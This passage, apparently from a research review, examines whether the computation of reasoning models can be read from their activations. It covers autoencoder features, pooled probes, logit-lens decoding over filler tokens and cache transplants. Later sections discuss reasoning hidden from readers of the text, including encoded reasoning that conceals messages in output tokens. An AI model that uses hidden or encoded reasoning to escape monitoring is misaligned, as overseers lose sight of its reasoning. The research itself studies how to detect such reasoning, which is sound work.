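$$\sum_s a_{ts} \sum_i f_i(x_s)\, O V d_i = \sum_i \Big( \sum_s a_{ts}\, f_i(x_s) \Big)\, O V d_i$$

to the residual stream there, where $V$ and $O$ are the head's value and output matrices. The large bracket is the strength of feature $i$ pooled over positions. The autoencoder gives the strengths but not the weights $a_{ts}$, because these depend on a query that doesn't exist until the model reaches position $t$. So even a complete and accurate feature list for every position can omit a quantity that the model goes on to use.

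Take a model that reads the numbers +3, −1 and +5 and will later need their total. Each position stores its own number along the same direction $d$. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the autoencoder needs one feature for $d$ ("adds") and another for $-d$ ("subtracts"). A later head gives each position a weight of one third and obtains

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(3 - 1 + 5) = \tfrac{7}{3},$$

which its output matrix multiplies by three. Until that step, the total of 7 exists nowhere in the network.

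The feature lists for the three positions are "adds 3", "subtracts 1" and "adds 5". All three are correct, but they don't show that the model will add the numbers. A head could instead attend only to the first two positions and get 2, or only to the third and get 5. The numbers +7, 0 and 0 also total 7 but have different feature lists, so a search for a feature that is active whenever the total is 7 would find nothing at these positions. The feature list for position $t$ can include the total once the head has combined the numbers. In a long trace, this may happen thousands of tokens after the model stored them.

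Feature lists can also mislead even when one position contains everything of interest, because a feature can be active without affecting anything later. For example, the second position might have an active feature for "this number is negative" that no later attention head uses.

A feature can also track a word rather than the reasoning step that usually goes with it. Models often write "wait" before they correct themselves, so a feature that responds to the word will be active at most corrections, but also in a sentence about waiting for a bus. To tell which one a feature tracks, researchers need to test it on texts that contain only the word or only the step.

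### Sparse autoencoders on reasoning models

In 2025, the interpretability company Goodfire trained two autoencoders on the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, one using general reasoning traces and the other using mathematical ones. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* reports that some of the features are for backtracking. The researchers also tried steering, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes. Using a "division" feature, they could change the operation from multiplication to division when the prompt asked for 1024 times 2. An "answer quickly" feature cut short the model's thinking about the meaning of life.

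When Goodfire steered R1 from the first token of its reasoning trace, the steering failed. It worked only after the model had written an opening such as "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…". More than 95 per cent of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,", and Goodfire suspects that the model treats this opening as part of the prompt. When the researchers steered some features more strongly, the model returned to its original behaviour before its output became incoherent. They had not yet studied either effect systematically. If the effects hold up, a feature's strength at one position isn't enough to predict what it will do, because the same change has different results at different places in the text.

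Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, looked specifically for features of reasoning. They used layer 19 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and an autoencoder with 65,536 features. (The two versions of the paper disagree on how much of the variance it explains: 68.5 per cent in one, 84.2 per cent in the other.) They chose ten words, such as "perhaps" and "alternatively", that are typical of reasoning traces, and scored each feature by

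$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\, H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{\neg R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{\neg R}}$$

Here $\mu_i^{R}$ is the feature's average strength from two tokens before one of these words to three tokens after it, and $\mu_i^{\neg R}$ is its average elsewhere. $H_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and is higher for features that respond evenly to all ten words. The researchers inspected the top 200 features by hand and kept 46 that seemed to reflect uncertainty, exploration or reflection. They then steered with seven of these on full benchmarks, taking the majority answer of four attempts. Four of the seven show the pattern:

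| Feature | AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer | MATH-500 | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 53.3% | 12,400 | 93.2% | 3,900 |
| 61104 (uncertainty) | 66.7% | 12,000 | 95.0% | 3,600 |
| 4395 (reflection) | 56.7% | 14,700 | 95.4% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 14,100 | 94.0% | 4,700 |
| 3942 | 56.7% | 11,100 | 93.0% | 3,400 |

On both benchmarks, the best accuracy and the longest traces come from different features, though Galichin and colleagues summarise the results as better performance together with longer traces. The best of the seven features on AIME 2024, feature 61104, raised accuracy by 13.4 points, which amounts to four of the 30 problems. Steering shows that adding these directions affects the output, but not that the model normally uses them to keep track of a solution.

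The selection method also favours features that track words, because it gives higher scores to features that are active next to ten chosen words. The researchers report that these features appear only after reasoning training, but so would features for words that the model started to use heavily during that training.

### Testing reasoning features with inserted words

A year later, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested this possibility in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. One of the models was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, with the same autoencoder. For each combination, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of a feature's most strongly activating tokens, usually three, into web text and measured how much the feature's activation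 rose.

Depending on the combination, between 45 and 90 per cent of the features responded to the inserted tokens. For the DeepSeek model, 77 of the 100 features selected on mathematical traces responded, as did 59 of the 100 selected on more general traces. These counts include weak responses. By the usual convention for standardised differences, 46 and 25 features, respectively, showed large effects. Ma and colleagues also classified each feature by its strongest response across several ways of inserting tokens, which raises the counts.

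They used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to examine 248 of the remaining features. For each one, it generated a hypothesis about what activates the feature, then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate it and paraphrased reasoning that should not. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

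This is good evidence that a large difference in activation between two kinds of text doesn't identify a reasoning feature, but weaker evidence that no such features exist. The test is strict, because a feature for one way of backtracking could be useful to the model and still not activate on some paraphrases. Ma and colleagues selected features by a criterion other than ReasonScore, so they did not directly test the 46 features of Galichin and colleagues. They also cut all texts into chunks of 64 tokens, so their test could not have detected a feature that depends on something the model worked out a thousand tokens earlier.

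Their theoretical argument suggests why autoencoders might favour words. Suppose every reasoning vector contains a fixed cue, such as the direction for "wait", plus a component that varies from one piece of reasoning to the next:

$$h = a v_1 + b g$$

The vector $g$ has an expected squared length of 1, spread over $k-1$ directions. The sparsity penalty, with weight $\lambda$, shrinks every strength by $\lambda/2$ and sets those below $\lambda/2$ to zero. With $a = b = 1$, 100 varying directions and $\lambda = 0.4$, the cue keeps a strength of 0.8. Each varying direction has a typical strength of 0.1, below the cut-off of 0.2, so the code retains at most 5.4 per cent of that component's energy. This deliberately simple model, which assumes a perfect dictionary, shows that a state can be missing from a feature list because it involves many directions at one position, just as a total can be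 missing because it involves many positions.

Some features affect the wording of a trace and little else. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trained sparse features to reproduce what reasoning training changed in the MLPs of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. About 5,600 of these features, 2.4 per cent of the total, were necessary and sufficient for the model to write hesitation words. Removing them made its responses shorter, often with no loss of accuracy. So a feature can be active at every hesitation and change the text without affecting the answer.

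### Autoencoders that take order into account

In a standard autoencoder, the training objective adds up a separate term for each position. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that this amounts to assuming that the codes at different positions are independent:

$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto \prod_{t=1}^{T} \exp\left(-\lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z_t)\right)$$

where $z_t$ lists the feature strengths at position $t$ and $\mathcal{R}$ is the sparsity penalty. It also means that the expected number of active features stays the same throughout a text. Real activations behave differently. The number of dimensions they occupy grows as the text goes on, and the vectors of the previous 500 tokens account for up to 80 per cent of the variance at a position. (In a model as wide as Gemma-2-2B, with 2,304 entries, 500 random directions would account for about 22 per cent of a random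 vector.) The assumption doesn't prevent an autoencoder from finding information about the context, since the vector at a position already contains some. But nothing in the objective rewards features that persist or connect positions.

Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each vector into a part that earlier positions predict and a part that is new:

$$\min \; \frac{1}{T} \sum_t \left\| x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(z_{n,t})$$

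An attention step over the earlier vectors produces the predictable code $z_{p,t}$, and an ordinary sparse encoder produces the new code $z_{n,t}$ from what is left. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as the best standard autoencoders. Lubana and colleagues also separated the slowly changing part of the activations from the fast-changing part. The predictable code had a similarity of 0.75 to the slow part, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard autoencoders. In stories, the predictable code grouped tokens by event, whereas the standard codes mostly grouped them by word.

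Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the usual encoder and change only the training. They reserve 20 per cent of the features for high-level content and add a loss that makes these features similar at neighbouring tokens. If $z_t^{(i)}$ lists the high-level features at a token of text $i$, $s$ is cosine similarity and a batch has $N$ pairs of tokens, the main term is

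$$-\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{\exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(i)})}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp s(z_t^{(i)}, z_{t-1}^{(j)})}$$

The loss is low when a token's high-level features resemble those of the token before it more than those of tokens from other texts. A second term makes the same comparison from the earlier token to the later one. Without the comparison to other texts, the loss could be low even if the features never changed.

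On Gemma-2-2B, the high-level features changed less from token to token than those of a similar autoencoder without this loss (0.10 against 0.15 on their measure), and both autoencoders explained the same share of variance. In Pythia-160m, a much smaller model, replacing the loss with a plain penalty on differences between neighbours lowered accuracy at identifying a question's subject by 7 points. Pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour raised accuracy at identifying which question a token came from by 11 points, but lowered accuracy at identifying its part of speech by 10 points.

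Either method could miss the running total. The temporal autoencoder still reads one position at a time, and its loss favours features that stay the same, whereas +3, −1 and +5 differ. Temporal Feature Analysis combines positions, but it learns how to weight them by predicting the current vector, and a later head may weight them quite differently. Both methods are better suited to information that changes slowly, such as the topic of a text or the stage a story has reached.

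Researchers have only begun to apply these tools to reasoning models. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) applies temporal autoencoders to reinforcement learning because reasoning unfolds over many tokens. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) proposes autoencoders for chunks of text.

### Probes that pool a whole trace

A researcher who already knows what to look for can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts it from activations. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained probes to predict which of four options a model would finally choose, given only part of its trace. Their attention probe learns how much weight to give each position. In its simplest form, such a probe computes

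$$\alpha_s = \frac{\exp(q \cdot x_s)}{\sum_r \exp(q \cdot x_r)}, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\Big( W \sum_s \alpha_s x_s \Big)$$

and training adjusts $q$ and $W$ to raise the probability of the model's eventual answer. Boppana and colleagues trained it on random lengths of trace, so that it would work at any point.

On 528 general-knowledge questions from MMLU-Redux, the attention probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with 88.0 per cent accuracy, averaged over all points in the trace. A linear probe, which reads a single position, reached 31.9 per cent; chance is about 28 per cent. This is the clearest sign in a large reasoning model that reading a single position can fail where pooling across positions succeeds.

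The attention probe could outperform the linear probe even if the model stored its expected answer in full at a few tokens. The attention probe could find those tokens, but the linear probe had to work at every position, including commas and routine calculations, and would fail nearly everywhere else. Boppana and colleagues interpret their result in much this way, as a sign that the state changes at specific tokens. Restricting the attention probe to its highest-weighted position would distinguish this explanation from one in which the answer is split across positions. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because the linear probe used training settings that the researchers had tuned for the attention probe. With some other settings, the attention probe performed at chance.

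As a control, they trained an attention probe on random labels, and it scored 28.2 per cent. This control can't show whether the probe does extra computation, because no probe can predict random labels on new questions, however much it computes. They nevertheless take the score as evidence that the probe only reads out information.

The probe can track the answer a model is expected to give while the model is still writing. When R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe put over 90 per cent of its confidence on one option from the start, and this didn't change as R1 went through all four options three times. For a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe first favoured the answer for Python 2, then switched at about the point where the trace mentioned the difference between versions. On MMLU-Redux, the probe often predicted the answer long before a language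 model reading the text could. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the probe and the language model reading the text improved at similar rates for R1.

Reconsiderations, realisations and backtracking were about half as frequent in the MMLU-Redux traces where the probe was confident throughout (0.020 per step) as in the others (0.045 per step). They tended to follow a change in the probe's prediction in some sets of traces and to precede one in others, and the pattern depended on the chosen window and threshold.

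The probe's predictions are accurate enough to save computation. On MMLU-Redux, Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 once the probe's confidence reached 95 per cent, which kept 97 per cent of the model's accuracy and saved 68 per cent of the tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, a threshold of 80 per cent also kept 97 per cent of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. The pooled activations therefore contain the answer, but the model may not combine them as the probe does. Pooling readouts can also recover hidden values from filler tokens, even though the text gives no clue to those values.

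### When one position is enough

When a model writes its answer, the last position must contain that answer, because the output matrix is applied only to that position's vector. The usefulness of single-position analysis depends on how much earlier one position holds the combined result. A transformer plausibly summarises as it goes, since attention at every position can collect earlier results and store them for later use. In the running-total example, the three positions could store 3, 2 and 7 instead of 3, −1 and 5. A feature list for the third position would then be enough to recover the total.

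State was concentrated in this way in several experiments. In the counting task of Shan and colleagues, replacing the state in one layer at a single list item usually made the model skip a record. Lubana and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B a 500-token walk through a small graph whose nodes were ordinary words, and the model had to infer which words could follow which. Replacing the predictable code at just the last position with another node's shifted the next-word predictions as the graph required, but for only four of the nine nodes. So one position can at least partly summarise a relation that the model has built up over hundreds of tokens.

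A cache transplant can distinguish a summary from a split state. Suppose a model processes +3, −1 and +5 in one run and +2, +6 and +1, which total 9, in another, with the same wording and number of tokens. The experimenter then copies cached keys and values, at all layers, from the second run into the first. The copying must happen after the model has processed the numbers and before it processes the question, so that it doesn't recompute the third entry.

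| Entries from the second run | Answer if each position stores its own number | Answer if the third position stores the total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 7 |
| Third position only | 3 | 9 |
| First and second positions | 13 | 7 |

If the model stores both the separate numbers and the total, the answers may match neither column or vary from prompt to prompt, so the experimenter needs both transplants. If text separates the numbers from the question, the model may have stored a summary there, and the experimenter would have to include those positions too.

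Even if the third position holds the total, the autoencoder's features may not capture it. To check this, the experimenter can replace the third position's vector with the autoencoder's reconstruction of the vector from the second run, and compute the keys and values from that. If transplanting the full vector gives 9 and transplanting the reconstruction doesn't, the total is at that position, in the part of the vector that the features leave out.

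## Decoding intermediate values from filler tokens

A cache transplant is easiest to interpret when the text at the chosen positions is the same in both runs and unrelated to the problem. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 50 placed between a question and its answer, meet both conditions. The same filler follows every question, so the text itself contains no information about which question the model was working on. Any information about the question that later passes get from these positions must come through cached keys and values.

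The question stays in the text, and the model can still read it directly when it answers. Filler tokens give the model more positions to compute at, but they don't raise the limit that its depth puts on sequential computation, because no intermediate result returns to the bottom layer as a token.

Early results on whether filler tokens improve accuracy were mixed. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with dots and saw no gain in accuracy on eight multiple-choice tasks. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a small transformer to decide whether a list contains three entries that sum to zero. It reached 100 per cent accuracy with dots, against 66 per cent without, but only if its training included worked solutions whose steps could run in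 parallel. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that recent commercial models benefit from filler without any such training.

In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) studied what models compute over filler tokens. They used two open-weight models whose internal states they could inspect, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). Neither had been trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning.

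### Four tasks with a known intermediate value

Each prompt instructed the model to answer at once and gave five worked examples, which also contained filler. The tasks all have at least one intermediate value that the model must find on the way to its answer:

- In one-fact addition, the model adds a two-digit number to a fact, such as the age at which Mozart died.
- In two-fact addition, it adds the atomic numbers of two elements.
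- In the letter task, it gives one letter of a name that it first has to recall, such as the last letter of the capital of Haryana.
- In systems of equations, it works through definitions of made-up variables. One prompt sets bec to 50 and cad to 2bec − 21, then asks for 2cad − 29. The values along the way are 50, 100, 79, 158 and 129.

Nothing in the last task requires recall, and the prompts include irrelevant variables, so the model has to pick out the right ones.

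| Task | Model | Correct without filler | Correct with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 21% | 24% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| Letter | DeepSeek V3 | 61% | 70% |
| Letter | Kimi K2 | 69% | 75% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| Systems of equations | Kimi K2 (easier version) | 18% | 36% |

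Counting filler produced a small net gain on two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3. Of 1,500 answers, 135 changed from wrong to right. Brauer and colleagues give a p-value of about 0.0005 for the net change, which implies that roughly 85 others changed from right to wrong.

Dots, numbers in order and letters in order worked about equally well. Scrambled numbers or letters gave about 10 points less on one-fact addition. Filler placed before the question gave no gain, as expected if filler positions have to attend to the question, because no position can attend to a later one. The gain grew with filler length, then levelled off and eventually shrank.

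Kimi K2.5, a later version with reasoning training, also benefited from filler tokens when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 39 to 48 per cent on two-fact addition and from 31 to 46 per cent on systems of equations. When they asked it to write the filler itself, it followed the format in 927 of 1,300 attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy on systems of equations from 28.7 to 39.2 per cent, and 25 counting tokens raised it to 45.8 per cent.

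### From the question through the filler to the answer

The researchers measured attention in DeepSeek V3 on one-fact addition. With or without filler, the position that produces the answer gives 70 to 90 per cent of its attention to the instructions and worked examples, which leaves 10 to 30 per cent for the question and any filler.

Without filler, attention from the answer position to the question peaks at 15.8 per cent, in layer 40. With filler, it falls to 3 or 4 per cent in that layer, and the filler receives 13 per cent with 10 dots or 18 per cent with 100. The filler positions give 5 to 12 per cent of their attention to the question in the middle layers, and late filler positions give about 20 per cent to earlier ones. Information can therefore pass from the question to the filler, from earlier filler positions to later ones, and then to the answer, in what Brauer and colleagues call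 a relay.

The number of dots alone can't explain the shift in attention. A hundred extra positions would receive some attention even if they held nothing useful, but with ten times as many dots, their total share of attention rose only from 13 to 18 per cent.

### Reading the filler with the logit lens

To find out what the filler positions contain, the researchers used the logit lens. It applies the model's output layer to an intermediate residual stream to see which tokens it favours. For the residual vector $x_s^{\ell}$ at position $s$ after layer $\ell$, it gives the distribution

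$$P(v \mid \ell, s) = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\, \text{norm}(x_s^{\ell})\right)_v$$

over tokens $v$, where $\text{norm}$ is the rescaling that the model applies before its output matrix $W_U$. After the last layer, this is simply the model's prediction for the next token. In earlier layers, the readout works only to the extent that the vector already represents a value in the same directions as the output layer does, and it is unreliable in the lowest layers.

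For two-fact addition, they measured how often the highest-ranked number at each layer and position was exactly the first addend $A_1$, the second addend $A_2$ or the sum. With 10 dots as filler, $A_1$ was clearest at the label "Filler:", just before the first dot, where the highest-ranked number in layer 50 matched it in 78.7 per cent of the examples that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly. $A_2$ peaked later, at one of the dots, with 57.8 per cent in layer 51. The sum appeared last and in the highest layers, reaching 88.5 per cent in layer 59 at the answer position. The order was the same in Kimi K2 and with other kinds and lengths of filler.

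Despite this order, Brauer and colleagues conclude that filler computation resembles an ordinary single pass spread over more positions, rather than the step-by-step work of a written trace. In the systems of equations without filler, the values of the chain appear one after another in successive layers at the answer position. With 25 dots, they appear in the same order by layer but are spread across the filler. When the model writes out its reasoning, each value instead appears just before the position where the model writes it. The researchers base their conclusion on a visual comparison for one task, but it fits the depth limit.

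On two-fact questions that the model got wrong, the addends were still readable but the correct sum was almost absent. The researchers take this to mean that the model recalled both facts but failed to add them. Part of the contrast comes from sorting the examples by whether the answer was correct, since a model about to give a wrong answer will seldom favour the right one in its last layers. The presence of both addends is stronger evidence. In DeepSeek V3, both were among the top two numbers pooled over the filler in 55 per cent of wrong answers, compared with 34 per cent of right ones, where the sum often took one of the two places. On questions about capital cities, by contrast, the capital's name was harder to find when the answer was wrong, so in some of those cases the model probably never recalled it.

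The main measurements come from versions of the models with weights compressed to 4 bits. In a higher-precision version of DeepSeek V3, the three values appeared with similar strength, but the peak for $A_2$ moved four positions later. A Jacobian lens, which also accounts for how later layers transform the vector, gave the same best layers and positions, with accuracies within 2 points.

### Swapping the filler's cache between questions

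To test whether the model uses the values that the logit lens finds, the researchers used 500 pairs of one-fact questions. The two questions in a pair add the same number $X$ to different facts. For example, one might ask for the atomic number of silicon plus 62, which is 76, and the other for the atomic number of tungsten plus 62, which is 136. For each pair, the researchers copied the filler tokens' cached keys and values at every layer from one question's run (the donor) into the other's (the target).

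With 100 dots, the donor's answer moved from rank 96 to rank 11 among roughly 129,000 vocabulary tokens. The model gave the donor's answer in 13 per cent of pairs, and in 22 per cent when the donor's answer had been right and the target's wrong. At the answer position, the model could still read the target's question directly, which may be one reason complete swaps were uncommon.

The filler's cached state therefore affects the answer. But because both questions add the same $X$, the result would look the same whether the filler supplied the fact and the model then added $X$, or the filler supplied the finished sum. Using a different $X$ in each question would separate these possibilities. If the donor question added 20 to tungsten's atomic number (74) and the target question added 62 to silicon's (14), a stored fact would push the answer towards 136 and a stored sum towards 94.

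The result also holds for values that the model has to calculate. In 409 pairs of equation problems with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, the donor's answer moved from rank 236 to rank 15. The transplant changed the model's answer in 34.7 per cent of pairs, but only 6.4 per cent gave the donor's answer, so most changes produced a third number. Mixing two runs can disrupt a calculation without transferring a specific value, so the donor answer's rise in rank is better evidence of transfer than the number of changed answers.

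The researchers also tested whether the model relies on the positions where the logit lens finds an addend. With 50 dots, the filler region of a two-fact question has 53 positions, including its label. They marked a position for an addend if, in at least one layer, that addend was the top number in more than 15 per cent of correct examples. They then paired questions that share one addend and differ in the other, so that only the differing addend could change the answer. There were 405 pairs for $A_1$ and 436 for $A_2$.

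| Addend that differs | Positions transplanted | Places gained by the donor's answer | Complete swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A_1$ | All 53 | 70 | 7.4% |
| $A_1$ | 12 marked for $A_1$ | 65 | 4.4% |
| $A_1$ | The other 41 | 12 | 0.0% |
| $A_2$ | All 53 | 58 | 2.8% |
| $A_2$ | 16 marked for $A_2$ | 49 | 1.1% |
| $A_2$ | The other 37 | 12 | 0.2% |

The 12 positions for $A_1$ recovered 93 per cent of the change in rank, and the 16 for $A_2$ recovered 85 per cent. On the stricter measure of complete swaps, they recovered only about 59 and 39 per cent, though these figures come from few cases and have wide margins of error. The remaining positions, though the majority, had little effect on either measure. This counts against the idea that any foreign material in the cache would have changed the answer as much.

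Each addend seems to be stored at several positions. When the researchers raised the threshold for marking a position to 20 or 30 per cent, fewer positions qualified and the transplant recovered less of the effect. The marked and unmarked positions also have separate effects of 65 and 12 places, which add up to more than the whole region's effect of 70. This can happen when positions partly duplicate one another.

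### Recovering values without knowing the answer

So far, the researchers knew which numbers to look for. They also built a pipeline that needs no training and no labelled intermediate values. It starts with logit-lens readouts at every filler position, in layers 30 to 60. Some tokens score highly in every example, such as the words of the prompt's format, so the pipeline subtracts each token's average probability over all $N$ examples at the same layer and position. If $P_e(v \mid \ell, s)$ is the probability in example $e$, the score of token $v$ is

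$$\text{score}_e(v) = \sum_{\ell,\, s} \left( P_e(v \mid \ell, s) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{e'} P_{e'}(v \mid \ell, s) \right)$$

The sum includes only the 30 highest-scoring tokens at each layer and position. Adding scores across positions can help reveal a value that is weakly present at many of them, which a search of single positions could miss. The pipeline passes the 50 tokens with the highest totals to a judge, another language model that guesses the hidden values without access to the question or the answer.

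In one example, the highest-ranked token was the Chinese word for boron. "Neptune", "93", "5", "Np" and "Californ" ranked lower. Boron is element 5 and neptunium (Np) is element 93. Their atomic numbers add up to 98, the atomic number of californium.

The following results are for questions the models answered correctly. A value counts as recovered if it is among the top two candidates. For two-fact addition, both addends must be in the top two.

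| Task | Model | Without a judge | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Two-fact addition | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2% | 51.1% | 82.3% |
| Two-fact addition | Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 75.7% | 90.0% |
| Letter | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9% | 85.9% | 92.7% |
| Letter | Kimi K2 | 62.4% | 83.9% | 90.2% |
| Systems of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1% | 82.6% | 82.6% |

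The judge might succeed by guessing typical values for each task. To rule this out, the researchers gave it the token list from a different example. Recovery then fell to about 1 per cent, and to zero for two-fact addition with DeepSeek V3.

Two more controls on two-fact addition tested how Sonnet, the judge, uses the list. When the researchers removed everything except numbers, Sonnet's success rate for DeepSeek V3 fell from 82.3 to 36.4 per cent, close to the rate without a judge. When they kept the words but replaced both addends with random numbers, the rate was 39.2 per cent. Brauer and colleagues infer that Sonnet picks numbers from the list rather than generating them. That inference is too strong for DeepSeek V3, because Sonnet still named both addends in 39.2 per cent of cases after they had been replaced. It presumably supplied the atomic numbers of the elements whose names remained.

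Those names also appear in the question. When the judge turns "boron" into 5, it may be using a word copied from the question rather than a number the model worked out. For two-fact addition, the rate without a judge is therefore better evidence of hidden calculation, and for DeepSeek V3 it is less than half the rate with one. The letter task doesn't have this problem because its question leaves out the name.

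The systems of equations give the clearest result. The middle value is among the readout's top two numbers in 82.1 per cent of examples, although it appears nowhere in the text and the judge adds almost nothing. The starting value, which the prompt does state, reaches the top two in only 2 per cent, so the readout is not simply repeating the prompt. When the middle value does not rank first, the top number is the next value in the chain in 67 per cent of cases and the final answer in 14 per cent.

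### Gains that don't depend on the question

Higher accuracy with filler tokens does not by itself show that the model calculates in them. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked Qwen3-235B to multiply four-digit numbers without worked examples. Its accuracy was 57.3 per cent without filler and 60.9 per cent with counting filler. When they blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, so that it could not hold any information about the numbers, accuracy was still 60.7 per cent. They suggest that filler can help by changing how attention is distributed or by shifting positions.

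The transplants show that the filler's state influences DeepSeek V3's answers, but they don't measure how much of the model's improvement comes from that influence. Preventing the filler tokens from attending to the question on the systems-of-equations task would show how much of the 30-point gain depends on that attention.

The effect of filler also varies more than the results for dots and counting suggest. Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models and 17 kinds of filler. Counting filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on multiplication from 71.8 to 81.8 per cent, but GPT-5.2's fell from 33.2 to 30.9 per cent. A list of animal names lowered Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy from 90.6 per cent to zero, because the model wrote at length instead of giving a short answer. Filler can therefore change how a model answers as well as how much it can compute.

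On another task, in which Qwen3-235B counted the variables in a piece of code, animal names used as filler helped more than Fibonacci numbers. The researchers took residual vectors from the run with animal names and patched them into the run with Fibonacci numbers. Patching the whole filler span at any tested layer up to layer 30 recovered over 90 per cent of the difference in accuracy. This is unsurprising in the lowest layers, where patching is nearly the same as replacing the tokens. Recovery fell to 40 per cent at layer 60 and was slightly negative from layer 70, which suggests that the useful information had already reached later positions by then.

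Patching a single position recovered nothing, and a probe on one position found no signal. A probe on the average of all filler positions predicted the correct answer with up to 70 per cent accuracy, where chance is 20 per cent. The useful state seems to be spread more widely here than the addends in DeepSeek V3, whose effect came mostly from about a dozen positions.

### Limits of the decoding method

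Brauer and colleagues conclude that computation hidden from a reader of the text can still be read from the residual stream, at least for tasks that divide cleanly into steps. Their evidence supports this for values that have names, such as numbers or cities. The logit lens returns tokens, so it doesn't suit a half-finished comparison, a probability distribution or an intention. It also doesn't show computation in attention patterns or in directions that the output layer doesn't use. Even the judge's neutral prompt contained a hint, since for two-fact addition it asked for two specific numbers.

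The models had also not been trained to conceal anything. Baherwani and colleagues came closer to a hidden task by instructing Claude Opus 4.5, in its system prompt, to answer "N/A" whenever a product was odd. Filler raised its success on those products from 33.5 to 44.5 per cent, with no significant gain for more complicated rules. But the model was following an instruction, and the researchers could not inspect its internal states. They also tried to strengthen the use of filler in Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning and with fine-tuning. Neither produced a benefit that lasted at test time, so there is still no model trained to use filler this way on which to test the decoder.

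A model hiding its reasoning might not use filler. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs*, a taxonomy published on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes hidden parallel computation from encoded reasoning, in which a model conceals messages in the tokens it writes. Unlike filler, these messages carry information through the text, so they allow further serial steps.

Another limit is that the transplants and the decoding used at most 100 filler items, far fewer than the thousands of tokens in a typical reasoning trace. Storage would be manageable for longer traces, since the residual vectors of DeepSeek V3 take up about 0.87 megabytes per position at 16 bits per number, or 3.5 gigabytes for 4,000 tokens. But hundreds of intermediate values would not fit in a single list of 50 tokens, so the decoder would have to work on short stretches. There would also be no natural average to subtract, since different traces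 have different words at the same position. The missing average may be a minor problem, because with 10 dots Sonnet still recovered both addends in 73.8 per cent of two-fact examples without the subtraction, compared with 82.4 per cent with it.

Ordinary reasoning traces are harder to decode than filler tokens because their tokens have content. When the model solved the systems of equations with written reasoning, the logit lens found each value just before the model wrote it. A decoder applied to such a trace would mostly return numbers already in the text, and a researcher would have to distinguish these from any value that the model computed but never wrote.

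## Testing whether the cache holds more than the text

Ordinary reasoning text has content, unlike filler tokens, so it is harder to separate the information carried by the text from the information carried by the cache. One approach is to delete a passage's cache entries after the model has processed both the passage and the text that follows it. The entries for the later text stay in place and may contain results that the remaining text doesn't mention.

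In uninterrupted generation, the full text determines the cache. After a deletion, the comparison is with the text that remains. Suppose a model processes a prompt $P$, a passage $T$ and a summary $M$, and then loses $T$. The entries for $M$ can come from two kinds of run:

$$C_{\text{kept}} = g(M \mid P, T), \qquad C_{\text{recomputed}} = g(M \mid P)$$

Here $g$ stands for the keys and values the model computes for $M$ given the preceding text. The tokens of $M$ are the same in both cases, so if the model does better with the kept entries, it has used something the words of the summary don't convey.

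### One summary with two caches

In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made this comparison at Microsoft Research. They trained reasoning models to work in blocks and to write a short summary, or memento, after each one. Once the summary is complete, the software removes the block's keys and values from memory. The model continues with the prompt, the summaries so far and the block it is writing.

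One problem asks for the sum of the tenth terms of all integer arithmetic sequences that start with 4 and contain both 24 and 34. In its first summary, Qwen3-32B wrote that the common difference must divide both 20 and 30, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. From then on the model had only this summary of the block of reasoning, and it reached the correct total, 178. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and summaries about 194.

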